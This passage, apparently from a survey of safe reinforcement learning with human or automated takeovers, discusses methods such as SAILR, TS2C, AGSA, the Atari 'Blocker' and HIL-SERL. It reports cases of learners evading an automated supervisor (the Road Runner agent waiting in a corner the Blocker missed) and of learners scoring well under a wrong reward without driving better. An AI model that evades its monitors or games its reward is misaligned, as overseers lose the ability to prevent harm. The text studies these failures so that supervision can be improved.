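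The last term lets a faster policy have more collisions. If the mixed policy earns 10 points more than the teacher and $w$ is 100, the limit rises by 0.1 collisions. This follows from putting progress and safety on one scale, but anyone who wants the learner to be at least as safe as the teacher may not accept this trade-off.

One theorem in the same appendix does cover the learner alone. If $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $D(s)$ is the disagreement between teacher and learner, then

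$$\bigl|J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{learner}})\bigr| \le \frac{\beta R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}}[D(s)] + \bigl|J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{mix}})\bigr|.$$

In the earlier example of distributional shift, $\beta$ times the average disagreement was 0.08. The first term is then 800, but the car can earn at most 100, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee there.

### A guarantee for the learner alone

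Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove a more useful result for a learner acting without its supervisor. Their method, SAILR, uses a backup policy $\mu$ that must be safe from the starting state but need not be good at the task. For a car, the backup policy might pull over and stop.

Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ estimate the discounted probability of an accident if the car takes action $a$ and the backup policy then drives. Let $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ be the estimate if the backup policy drives from now on. The backup takes over when

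$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \tau.$$

Suppose the learner's action carries an accident risk of 30% and the backup's carries 1%. The difference is 29 percentage points, so the backup takes over. If the car is already skidding and the risk is 95% either way, the learner keeps control. A rule based only on total risk would take over here, although the backup couldn't help. Unlike TS2C's published formula, SAILR's rule also scores the specific action the learner has drawn, so the risk of a rare swerve isn't averaged with that of the learner's other possible actions.

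SAILR addresses reliance on the supervisor by ending the learner's record of the drive with a penalty when the backup takes over. The real car continues under the backup, but its later rewards don't count for the learner. In the road's-edge example, drifting brings a penalty instead of the 40 metres that the teacher would gain after a rescue. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the best policy in this modified task never triggers a takeover, provided that every state has at least one action that the rule allows. This condition can fail if the backup has an option that the learner lacks, such as an emergency cut-off.

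For the mixed policy, the discounted probability of an accident is at most

$$\text{risk}(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \le \bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\tau+\sigma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\sigma$ limits how much the critic may understate the risk from one step to the next. Overstating it doesn't weaken this guarantee. If $R$ is the size of the takeover penalty and $\Delta$ is how far the learner's return in the modified task falls short of the best possible one, then for the learner alone

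$$\text{risk}(\pi_{\text{learner}}) \le \text{risk}(\pi_{\text{mix}}) + \frac{\Delta}{R},$$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{learner}}) \le \left(R + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)P(\pi^*) + \Delta.$$

$P(\pi^*)$ is the probability, again with later steps counting for less, that the best policy would trigger a takeover.

Suppose the backup has a 1% accident risk from the start, $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both zero, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The mixed policy's risk is then at most 1%. With a penalty of 1, as in Wagener and colleagues' main theorem, a learner that falls short of the best return by 1 point out of a possible 100 has a risk bound of 101%, which guarantees nothing. A penalty of 100 lowers the bound to 2% if the learner still gets as close to the best return.

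The larger penalty can reduce performance. If the best policy would trigger a takeover with a probability of 0.1, the first term of the bound on lost return rises from 10.1 to 20. Wagener and colleagues point out that any method with takeovers has this kind of drawback, because the learner can't explore where the supervisor stops it. They let the program keep improving its risk estimates during training, which can reduce false alarms.

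The guarantee still depends on an accurate estimate of danger. A $\sigma$ of only 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the risk bound, and so does a $\tau$ of 0.001. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training attempts than standard safe-learning methods, and its learners performed well without the backup.

### Training under weaker teachers

The main EGPO experiments used a teacher that succeeded in 86% of test drives. Peng and colleagues also tried two unfinished versions of that teacher, with success rates of 60% and 30%. Better teachers led to fewer collisions in training and higher returns for the learner. Peng and colleagues suggest that an immature teacher takes over chaotically and disrupts the learner's exploration. An unfinished teacher may also differ in how random its actions are, which changes which of the learner's actions the likelihood rule accepts. The experiment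 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's driving skill.

With the strongest teacher, EGPO's learner roughly matched the teacher's progress but didn't exceed it, averaging a test return of 388 compared with the teacher's 392.

Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in MetaDrive with strong, medium and weak teachers, saved at different stages of the same kind of PPO training, and ran every method four times. TS2C's learner reached about the same return within 200,000 steps under all three teachers and clearly surpassed the medium and weak ones. EGPO and the adapted version of importance advising did much worse under those two teachers and stayed near the teachers' own level. TS2C also had fewer collisions in training than either method.

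Part of the explanation may be that a weak teacher rarely takes over under the value rule. In the example with the slow car, swerving off the road had an expected loss of 19.3, so the teacher took over. A weak teacher that usually crashes soon might earn 6 by following the slow car and 5 after the swerve. The loss is then 1, below the threshold of 1.2, so the teacher doesn't take over and the learner leaves the road. A weak teacher therefore does little to limit the learner's performance or keep the learner safe.

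TS2C had fewer training collisions than SAC and PPO without a teacher, even when its teacher was weak. The improvement may come from the takeovers or from the 50,000 steps of the teacher's driving added to the replay buffer during the warm-up. Xue and colleagues separately varied the switch rule, the takeover penalty, the ensemble and the variance threshold, but they report no version with the warm-up data and no takeovers. During the warm-up, the teacher drives unsupervised and with added noise, so with a weak teacher this would be the riskiest part of training on a real road.

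### When a good teacher is a bad supervisor

A teacher's success rate doesn't determine how well it supervises. Xue and colleagues also trained teachers with PPO, SAC and behaviour cloning. TS2C's learners outperformed all three teachers, but EGPO did very badly with the SAC teacher because that teacher's actions varied too little for the likelihood rule to work well.

A more consistent teacher might drive better. But if its steering had a standard deviation of only 0.02, the rule would reject any steering more than 0.07 from the teacher's average, which is almost everything a beginner proposes.

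TS2C avoids this problem because it uses the teacher's actions and estimated returns, not its action probabilities. The teacher could even be a deterministic, hand-written controller. But the method then depends on its critics, whose training data may contain few examples of the actions a better driver would choose.

### Clumsy human control

People can be poor teachers too, even when they are good at the task. HACO's learners, for example, inherited the caution of their human supervisors. The test results in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* suggest what this caution cost:

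| Driver | Test success | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 98% | 358 |
| HACO | 83% | 349 |
| SAC with a fixed collision penalty | 82% | 387 |

HACO and SAC succeeded about equally often, but SAC had a higher return in these tests, where the reward includes speed. HACO's return was close to the human's. We should expect this from a method without a reward, since it can't learn that driving faster would score better. But the returns vary a lot, with standard deviations of 35 for SAC and 86 for the human, so the table is only weak evidence.

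Taking over a humanoid robot is harder than driving a car with a steering wheel. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid whose body and hands are controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When a supervisor sees a failure coming, the robot pauses. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset copies the robot's pose as closely as possible, then controls it by moving their own body.

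The match between operator and robot is never perfect, and the operator can't feel what the robot touches. Even skilled operators first hesitate, pull the hand back or take time to get used to the robot's position. *ROVE* calls this the *adaptation stage*, and the useful correction starts only after it. Imitating the whole takeover teaches the robot the hesitation along with the correction. HG-DAgger's policy, trained this way, became hesitant and did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

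ROVE estimates which of the human's actions helped. Each step has a reward of −1, success ends the attempt with a reward of 0, and failure brings a 500-point penalty. After a takeover, the operator fumbles through an adaptation stage, and the end of that stage brings another 500-point penalty. Because a state's value includes all later rewards, this penalty lowers the value of the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling, but not of the recovery that follows. RLIF instead penalises the step just before a takeover, so its penalty would not lower the value of the fumbling.

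A critic that estimated average results would also be too pessimistic about states from which a good operator could recover. Suppose half of the attempts from a state end with a return of −100 and half with −600. The average is −350. ROVE gives more weight to errors where the outcome was better than the estimate. If those errors have a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.1, the estimate $v$ satisfies

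$$0.9\,(-100 - v) = 0.1\,(v + 600),$$

which gives $v = -150$. The value is now closer to what a good recovery achieves.

ROVE then scores short sequences of 16 actions by how much they improve the situation. If a sequence starts in a state worth −300 and ends in one worth −250, its score is −16 − 250 + 300 = 34. If the operator hesitates and the value stays at −300, the score is −16. The program labels the top 30% of sequences as good and the rest as bad, then trains the policy on all the sequences with their labels. When the robot acts, the program steers its movements toward those associated with the good label.

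The robot wiped marks off a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. Over three rounds of data collection and training, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% with the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% with the toaster. Each policy had only 20 test attempts with the whiteboard and 30 with the toaster, so the gains amount to 7 and 9 more successes.

*ROVE* also tests the penalty's timing. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success with the whiteboard from 80% to 50%, but this version also scored sequences of 50 actions instead of 16. With the longer sequences and the usual timing, success was 65%. The change in timing alone therefore came with a drop of 15 percentage points, or three attempts out of 20, which could easily be chance.

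When trained only on robot data, the critic overestimated the value of a half-wiped board. Adding videos of people doing the task reduced this error. Without the videos, the critic might have labelled unfinished work as progress, and the policy would have learned from the wrong label.

### What it takes to surpass a teacher

A learner can improve on its teacher only if the switch rule lets it act differently for long enough to find something better. A likelihood rule may allow small improvements, as EGPO's good result on Pendulum suggests. It usually blocks a new manoeuvre such as overtaking, so the supervisor has to judge such manoeuvres by their consequences instead.

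The learner also needs some way to measure the improvement. EGPO and TS2C use the simulator's reward, and ROVE uses human judgements of success and of when a recovery begins. HACO and HG-DAgger have no such measure. They can combine a human's best corrections into a policy that makes fewer mistakes than the human, but they can't identify better actions that the human never takes.

A wrong measure of performance can be worse than none, because the learner can then outscore the teacher without driving better. Suppose a learner saves three seconds by squeezing past a car, but clips the car's mirror in one drive out of ten. If the reward counts only distance and speed, this learner scores higher than a careful teacher, and the value rule would rarely trigger a takeover.

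For this reason, TS2C's higher returns don't show that its learners drive better than their teachers in every respect. Xue and colleagues report the learners' returns and success rates in testing and their collisions in training. Their graphs don't show how often the learners collided when driving alone, so the learners may owe some of their advantage to taking more risks.

A slow teacher that can reliably stop the car may be more useful than a fast one that misjudges danger. While the teacher prevents crashes, the learner can learn from a reward to drive faster at little risk. If the teacher misjudges danger, the learner can discover the mistake only by crashing, unless someone else supplies a better estimate of the risk.

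## Human attention and automated supervisors

A human can often supply that estimate, but only while watching the learner. Because training may take millions of steps, researchers have tried training a program on the human's decisions so that it can watch the learner instead.

### Preventing catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tried this with three Atari games. Mistakes in these games cause no real harm, so they chose certain events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the learner's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the learner must not shoot the barriers that shelter it. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mainly means keeping away from the Coyote.

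For the first 4.5 hours of training, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the human blocked it (in Pong, the paddle moved up instead) and the learner received a penalty. The program recorded every state, the proposed action and whether the human blocked it. A neural network called the *Blocker* learned to predict these decisions, then replaced the human for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action, so the threshold for blocking could start very low and rise only until the learner was able to make progress.

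Without supervision, learners had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker supervised them, they had none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still 100 deaths per million frames.

The Pong Blocker also worked for learners it had not trained with. One of them had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped all its attempts.

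### Why a penalty was not enough

Saunders and colleagues also trained learners that received the penalty but had no Blocker. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any score the learner could gain from a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These learners had far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but their catastrophe rate didn't approach zero in any of the three games.

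To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong learner still *attempted* catastrophes under the Blocker. They varied whether the network kept learning and whether its choice of actions was random.

| Network | Choice of actions | Attempts per game |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning | random | 0.012 |
| Still learning | always the most likely action | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off | random | 0.003 |
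| Learning switched off | always the most likely action | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the network was still learning, so random exploration can't be the main cause of the catastrophic actions. The learner seems to have forgotten the danger. A good player rarely goes near the forbidden zone, so its recent experience contains few examples of the penalty, and further training can overwrite what it learned. Even after the learner had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

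Gradually withdrawing a supervisor can be risky because a learner that has stopped needing help may need it again if its training continues.

### How the Blocker failed

Learners in Road Runner can score more by dying at the right moment, because they then repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of dying for points. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised learner. The learner now ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote.

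This position looked different from those in the 20,000 frames the Blocker had learned from, which is presumably why the Blocker missed it. The learner tried many ways of playing, and training reinforced one that scored well and got past the Blocker. Distributional shift is therefore especially harmful to an automated supervisor, because training tends to move the learner toward situations the supervisor misses.

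Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data and then retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Human labelling mistakes must therefore have caused part of the failure. But someone had to notice the deaths before anyone could correct the labels, and at the higher rate there were about 2,000 deaths per million frames.

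### The cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the watching time $C$ with the formula

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the human's time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and a ratio of 166. Their product is about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

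The ratio was low because the untrained learner kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames, it had learned to stay away, and $\rho$ had risen to about 100,000. If $\rho$ had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. A cautious learner is safer, but training the Blocker with one takes much longer.

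Penalties can have the same effect. In Space Invaders, after the human had stopped the learner from shooting the left barrier, the learner stayed to the left of it and never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimate that collecting examples for all three barriers would have taken 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some games with the learner in the middle or on the right.

Other dangers come late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would have to watch for a year or more. If the human needed 0.8 seconds per frame, as in Pong, watching would take two and a half years without a break.

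These estimates come from 2017 and assume learners that need millions of frames. HACO's learner needed only 30,000 steps, which a human could supervise in 50 minutes. Faster learning reduces the time a human spends supervising, but it doesn't make rare dangers more common. A Blocker for pedestrians who run into the road would still need many examples of this happening.

Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately looking for catastrophes, for instance with a learner that explores aggressively at the start. That would lower $\rho$, but it relies on the human to stop every attempt. For driving, this would be acceptable only in a simulator.

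### Dangers a human can stop

All the catastrophes in the Atari study were what Saunders and colleagues call *locally avoidable*, meaning that a last-moment correction prevents them. The human only had to recognise the danger and know a safe action, and didn't need to be good at the game. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake may happen hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle.

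The faster a car is moving, the earlier a correction has to come. The car in the braking example needed about 8 metres to stop from 10 metres a second. If the human takes one second to notice the danger and press the pedal, the car travels another 10 metres, so the danger has to be visible from about 18 metres away. At 20 metres a second, the car travels 20 metres during the reaction and about 32 while braking, so the danger has to be visible from about 52 metres away.

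A child who steps out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead is too close in both cases. A supervisor could still prevent the accident by slowing the car as soon as the parked cars come into view, but this takes foresight and would look like an unnecessary takeover on most days, when no child appears.

The Atari supervisors also saw each proposed action before it took effect, and they could slow the game down. A human supervisor in a car has to infer what the learner is about to do from the car's movement, and can't slow the traffic.

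### Tired and late supervisors

Researchers already plan for fatigue. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, each session lasted nearly an hour, and the human then rested for at least three hours. On that schedule, a supervisor can work about two hours in an eight-hour day, so the 110 days of watching Pong would take more than 1,300 working days.

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan asked the students who supervised the learner to rate each method out of 5 on how much concentration it demanded, how much stress it caused and how well the learner performed. The students had little or no experience of MetaDrive.

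| Method | Who decides when to take over | Concentration | Stress | Learner's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | human | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| RLIF | human | 4.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Failure detection | program | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| AGSA | program | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

AGSA is the paper's own method, described below. Constant watching was clearly more demanding than waiting to be called, although the ratings don't measure how much people's reactions slowed as they tired.

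To imitate remote operation, Xue, An and Yan also delayed the controls and sped up the simulator at random. Under these conditions, PVP's learner succeeded in only 17% of test drives after 20,000 steps, compared with 46% after 10,000 steps in Cai and colleagues' experiments. Late and inexperienced supervision may explain the difference, but Xue, An and Yan report no results without the delays, so we can't tell how much of the difference the delays caused.

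Inconsistent decisions are a further problem for a program that copies them. If people respond to recent progress, as the supervisors' behaviour in *Q-OIL* suggests, they may take over in a given state on one occasion and not on another. A classifier that receives only the current state then learns from contradictory labels. The program also copies people's excessive caution. In an example from Xue, An and Yan, a program trained on human takeovers called for help when the car was driving correctly near a danger, probably because people had taken over too early in similar places.

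### Short takeovers or long ones

The length of each takeover matters too. HACO's test success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.397 when its supervisor took over less often but for longer. Its average test return also fell, from 349 to 220, while collisions per drive barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.87.

The lower success rate seems to come from a single run, so the person or chance may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large. Short takeovers give HACO's learner more penalties to learn from. They also return control sooner, so the learner gets more practice just after a dangerous moment.

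Xue, An and Yan found a similar pattern with simulated robots and trained programs in place of humans. When they increased the fixed length of each takeover from 4 steps to 10, the average score fell from 94 to 31 for a hopping robot, from 118 to 64 for a walking one and from 87 to 80 for a running one. AGSA's learner doesn't train on the supervisor's actions, so a lack of varied demonstrations can't explain the lower scores. They suggest that long takeovers increase the distributional shift and that a poor supervisor may end the attempt early.

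Frequent switching therefore seems to help the learner but tires a human, which is another argument for automated supervisors.

### Learning from ratings

Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy (AGSA) trains a *gating agent* to decide when a human should take over. The gating agent estimates two long-term values from the current state, $Q_g(s,1)$ for calling the human and $Q_g(s,0)$ for leaving the learner in control. It calls the human if the first is higher.

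Its training signal comes from ratings, which people can give without the time pressure of a takeover. After each call, the human answers two questions: whether the situation deserved a takeover, and whether this takeover went better than the previous one. A network learns a reward $r_\psi$ from the comparisons. If $R$ and $R'$ are the total rewards it assigns to the new and previous takeovers, the predicted probability that the human prefers the new one is

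$$P = \frac{e^{R}}{e^{R} + e^{R'}}.$$

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the answers. The gating agent's own reward is the answer to the first question plus a small multiple of $r_\psi$.

The learner's reward is the same as RLIF's, with a penalty just before each takeover. Its training data exclude the human's actions, so it can't learn bad habits from the human's clumsy driving.

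The next table gives the results for student supervisors in MetaDrive after 20,000 training steps. The human steps include watching as well as driving.

| Method | Human steps | Training cost | Test success | Cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 6.1 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 3.9 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 0% | 8.4 |
| Failure detection | 9,400 | 66 | 0% | 1.9 |
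| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 5.8 |

AGSA needed a human for 60% fewer steps than PVP and RLIF, and had the fewest violations in training. But its learner failed on most test drives and had nearly six violations per drive, so none of these learners was close to safe. The count of human steps appears to exclude the time people spent on ratings. These people could also pause the simulator or decline a call, which would be impossible in traffic.

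In the tests with simulated robots, a program generated the ratings from the true rewards and from estimates of future reward. AGSA's strong scores there show what it can do with accurate ratings. Its guarantee depends on accuracy too. Xue, An and Yan prove that the mixed policy's return is at least the better of the human's and the learner's, minus

$$\frac{2\varepsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 per step allows a loss of 20 points. An error of 0.005 allows a loss of 100, the highest possible return if no step earns more than 1.

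### Predicting when a human would object

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* needs no ratings. Its network takes the state and the learner's proposed action, and is meant to output a high value $Q^I(s,a)$ when a human would take over. According to the project page, the human demonstrates one or two drives before the program starts determining when to request help.

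The main part of the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(Q^I(s,a_h)+1\bigr)^2\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[f(a_n,a_h)\,\bigl(Q^I(s,a_n)-1\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $f$ is 1 if the squared distance between the learner's action $a_n$ and the human's action $a_h$ exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. These are PVP's labels with the signs reversed. But PVP uses the action that the human rejected at the time, while AIM asks the current policy for a new proposal whenever it trains.

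Suppose the human once braked fully, at −1.0, when the learner proposed +0.2. The squared distance is 1.44, so with a threshold of 0.05 the proposal gets the label +1 and the program would call for help. After more training, the learner proposes −0.9 in the same state. The squared distance is then 0.01, which is below the threshold, so the +1 label no longer applies. Because −0.9 is close to the human's −1.0, the network's output for it also falls toward −1, and the program stops calling for help once the learner has learned the correction.

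A rule based on uncertainty may lack this flexibility. In one example, a car in front turned suddenly and a human would have taken over, but the learner's uncertainty stayed low. In another, the rule called for help on a bend the learner could already handle. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* reports a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in both human takeover cost and learning efficiency.

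A second part of the loss passes warnings back to earlier steps, so that the program can call for help before the danger is close. The published formula uses the highest output across all actions in the next state. Taken literally, this could spread warnings too widely, because almost every state has some action that would alarm a human. Using the output for the learner's own next action would avoid this.

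AIM's more serious weakness is that it learns only from situations in which a human was in control. If the program fails to call the human and the car crashes, the loss contains no label for the mistake. The program could therefore keep missing a danger that was absent from the first few drives and doesn't resemble anything in them.

### Automating the correction

AGSA and AIM still need a human to drive after each call. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) also automate this step for a robot arm. Their program receives camera images, a written instruction and the proposed action. It looks for attempts that have stopped making progress, which they believe take up more human time than unsafe behaviour.

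A network first learns a progress value $V$ from recorded attempts. In a successful attempt, the label rises evenly from 0 to 1, and in a failed one it is 0 throughout. The program then measures how far recent progress has fallen short of 0.005 per step:

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\,\bigl(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\bigr),$$

where $\Delta V$ is the change in value over one step. A second network predicts this quantity, and the program takes over when the prediction is zero or higher. If the value has stayed at 0.4 for eight steps, $R_t$ is about 0.017 and the program takes over. If the value has risen by 0.01 at every step to reach 0.4, $R_t$ is about −0.017 and the policy keeps control. These numbers are close together, so a small prediction error could change the decision. The appendix also describes a classifier trained on labelled stalls, which may be more reliable.

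The program chooses a correction by searching a memory of 120 to 240 past situations for the one most similar to the present. Each past situation is paired with a better state that the robot reached later in the same attempt. A recovery policy, trained by imitation, then moves the arm toward the state paired with the closest match.

*UniIntervene++*, introduced earlier, replaces the fixed trigger with a scheduler that learns during training. The scheduler receives image features and a record of recent results, and chooses among three controllers:

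- the learner's current policy
- a controller that steers the arm back toward a successful demonstration
- *CodePolicy*, a structured program of movements and grips that uses the estimated positions of objects.

The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus penalties for using either form of help and for taking a long time. The scheduler must also run periodic trials in which the learner acts without help. If the arm makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far, later trials become longer. Without these trials, the scheduler might keep choosing a reliable helper and never collect evidence that the learner had improved.

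The two papers measured human effort as the share of training steps under human control. In HIL-SERL, the comparison method, the human makes all corrections.

| Experiments | Method | Human control | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | HIL-SERL | 34.3% | 81% |
| UniIntervene | UniIntervene | 14.6% | 88% |
| UniIntervene++ | HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 84% |
| UniIntervene++ | UniIntervene | 18.8% | 84% |
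| UniIntervene++ | UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 90% |

Each paper's experiments covered five tasks, three of which were the same or nearly the same in both. On one of these, wiping a whiteboard, HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5% of steps in the first paper and 63.1% in the second, so the amount of help evidently depends heavily on the operator or the set-up. UniIntervene's figures for wiping the whiteboard and inserting a tube are identical in both papers, at 10.9% and 15.8%, so those in the second may come from the original runs.

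Humans and automated helpers together controlled 56% of the steps in *UniIntervene++*, so its low figure doesn't mean that the learner trained mostly alone. On a task that involved moving a ring, though, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

Much of the human's work has also moved to supplying a program that can already do much of the task. Such a program is needed because, without CodePolicy and without human corrections, the success rate was zero on both tasks tested. The share of steps under human control doesn't include the effort of supplying it.

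### Who checks the automated supervisor?

False alarms are easy to find because each one calls a human or interrupts the learner, but a missed danger goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. In AGSA, the human rates only the calls that the gating agent makes, so the ratings can correct unnecessary calls but not failures to call.

UniIntervene's trigger agrees well with its test labels, scoring 0.88 out of 1 on F1, which counts both false alarms and misses. But a program produced the labels by looking for plateaus and drops in the same progress value that drives the trigger. If the value function scores a stalled attempt as progress, the labels contain the same error. Deng, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a poor value function can make the trigger fire too early or too late, and that the memory may not help with new kinds of failure.

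Checking a supervisor against fresh human judgements takes a lot of human time. To be 95% confident that a Blocker misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 catastrophic actions, we would need it to catch about 30,000 independent examples without a miss. At the rates from the start of the Pong experiment, a human would need 30,000 × 166 × 0.8 seconds, or about 46 days, to label the data. With a careful learner that takes 100,000 actions for each catastrophic one, labelling would take 76 years. Even then, the result would hold only for actions like those in the test, and the learner in Road Runner found one that was unlike them.

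Testing the supervisor is much easier in a simulator that records accidents automatically. Researchers can also train a learner to cause accidents and see whether any get past the supervisor, as Saunders and colleagues did on a small scale with Pong. Neither test covers dangers that the simulator leaves out.

On real robots, the last check is still a human who can override everything. At the average rate for UniIntervene++, that person would control the arm for about 28 seconds in an hour of training. Those seconds could come at any time, so the person may have to watch for the whole hour, and long idle periods probably slow their reactions.

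As an alternative, Saunders and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar situations the program could block the action and send it to a human to judge later. The human then doesn't have to watch constantly, but this works only if the machine can safely stop and wait for the answer, which a robot arm usually can but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't.

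## Takeovers in training real robots

When a robot trains outside a simulator, someone has to set up every new attempt, and a mistake can break a part or injure a person. Researchers have still used takeovers to train robot arms, mobile robots and a car. Their experiments give good evidence about how quickly the robots learned, but much less about accidents during training.

### HIL-SERL

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) taught robot arms to assemble parts of a computer, a shelf and a car dashboard, among other tasks. Their method, HIL-SERL, has four training stages, and later researchers often compare their own methods with it.

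1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images. It then supplies the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The learner practises while the operator watches. To take over, the operator pushes or twists a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the gripper in the same direction.
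4. The program stores the learner's own steps in a second buffer and takeover steps in both. Each training batch draws half its steps from each buffer, and an ordinary off-policy algorithm updates the critic and the policy.

The two buffers give human actions extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 4,000 steps and the other holds 32,000, each demonstrated step enters a batch eight times as often as one of the learner's own steps, and each takeover step nine times as often. But the critic still scores human actions by the reward, so the learner can replace them when it finds better ones.

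The success classifier is a weak point because the learner will practise whatever the classifier rewards. Its accuracy was generally above 95%, but it judges every step. If it wrongly reported success on 1% of images, independently, an attempt of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false success. Real errors tend to cluster in similar images, and the learner can come to favour actions that produce those images. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples where the classifier wrongly reported success.

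### Results against imitation

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of twelve tasks. The table shows ten of those tasks. The imitation method is HG-DAgger, except in the last two rows, where it is behaviour cloning.

| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success, imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
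| Install a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand over an object (two arms) | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
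| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

A perfect score in 100 attempts is impressive but doesn't rule out occasional failures. A robot that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 100 attempts.

HG-DAgger had as many training attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections, so the comparison is fair in terms of human effort. Unlike HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL also learned from the reward and its own practice. Its takeover rate eventually fell to zero, while HG-DAgger's did not fall steadily.

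The reward also explains the learner's speed. In the memory-card task, the learner acts ten times a second and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.97. At the start of an attempt, a success after 8.3 seconds is worth $0.97^{83}$, or about 0.08, while one after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23. Training therefore favours faster movements, whereas imitation copies the operator's pace.

Luo and colleagues also looked at where the gripper went during practice with the memory card. Under HIL-SERL, its positions gradually formed a funnel that narrowed toward the slot, while under HG-DAgger they stayed more spread out. The researchers then added small random changes to the learner's actions and measured how much the critic's estimates varied. The variation grew inside the funnel, so the critic had learned where precision mattered. Torrey and Taylor's importance score uses a similar idea.

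### How much the corrections contributed

To test how much the corrections mattered, Luo and colleagues left them out and increased the number of demonstrations tenfold, to 200. The learner then succeeded in 48% of attempts with the memory card and none with the dashboard. The extra demonstrations did not make up for the missing corrections, which fits DAgger's argument that a learner needs examples of recovering from its own mistakes. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the success rate was zero on all three tasks tested.

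In the third task, flipping an object in a pan, the learner given 200 demonstrations and no corrections reached 100%. Corrections are hard to give during such a fast movement. For the Jenga task, the researchers used 30 demonstrations and no corrections. These two results support combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning, but they aren't evidence that takeovers help.

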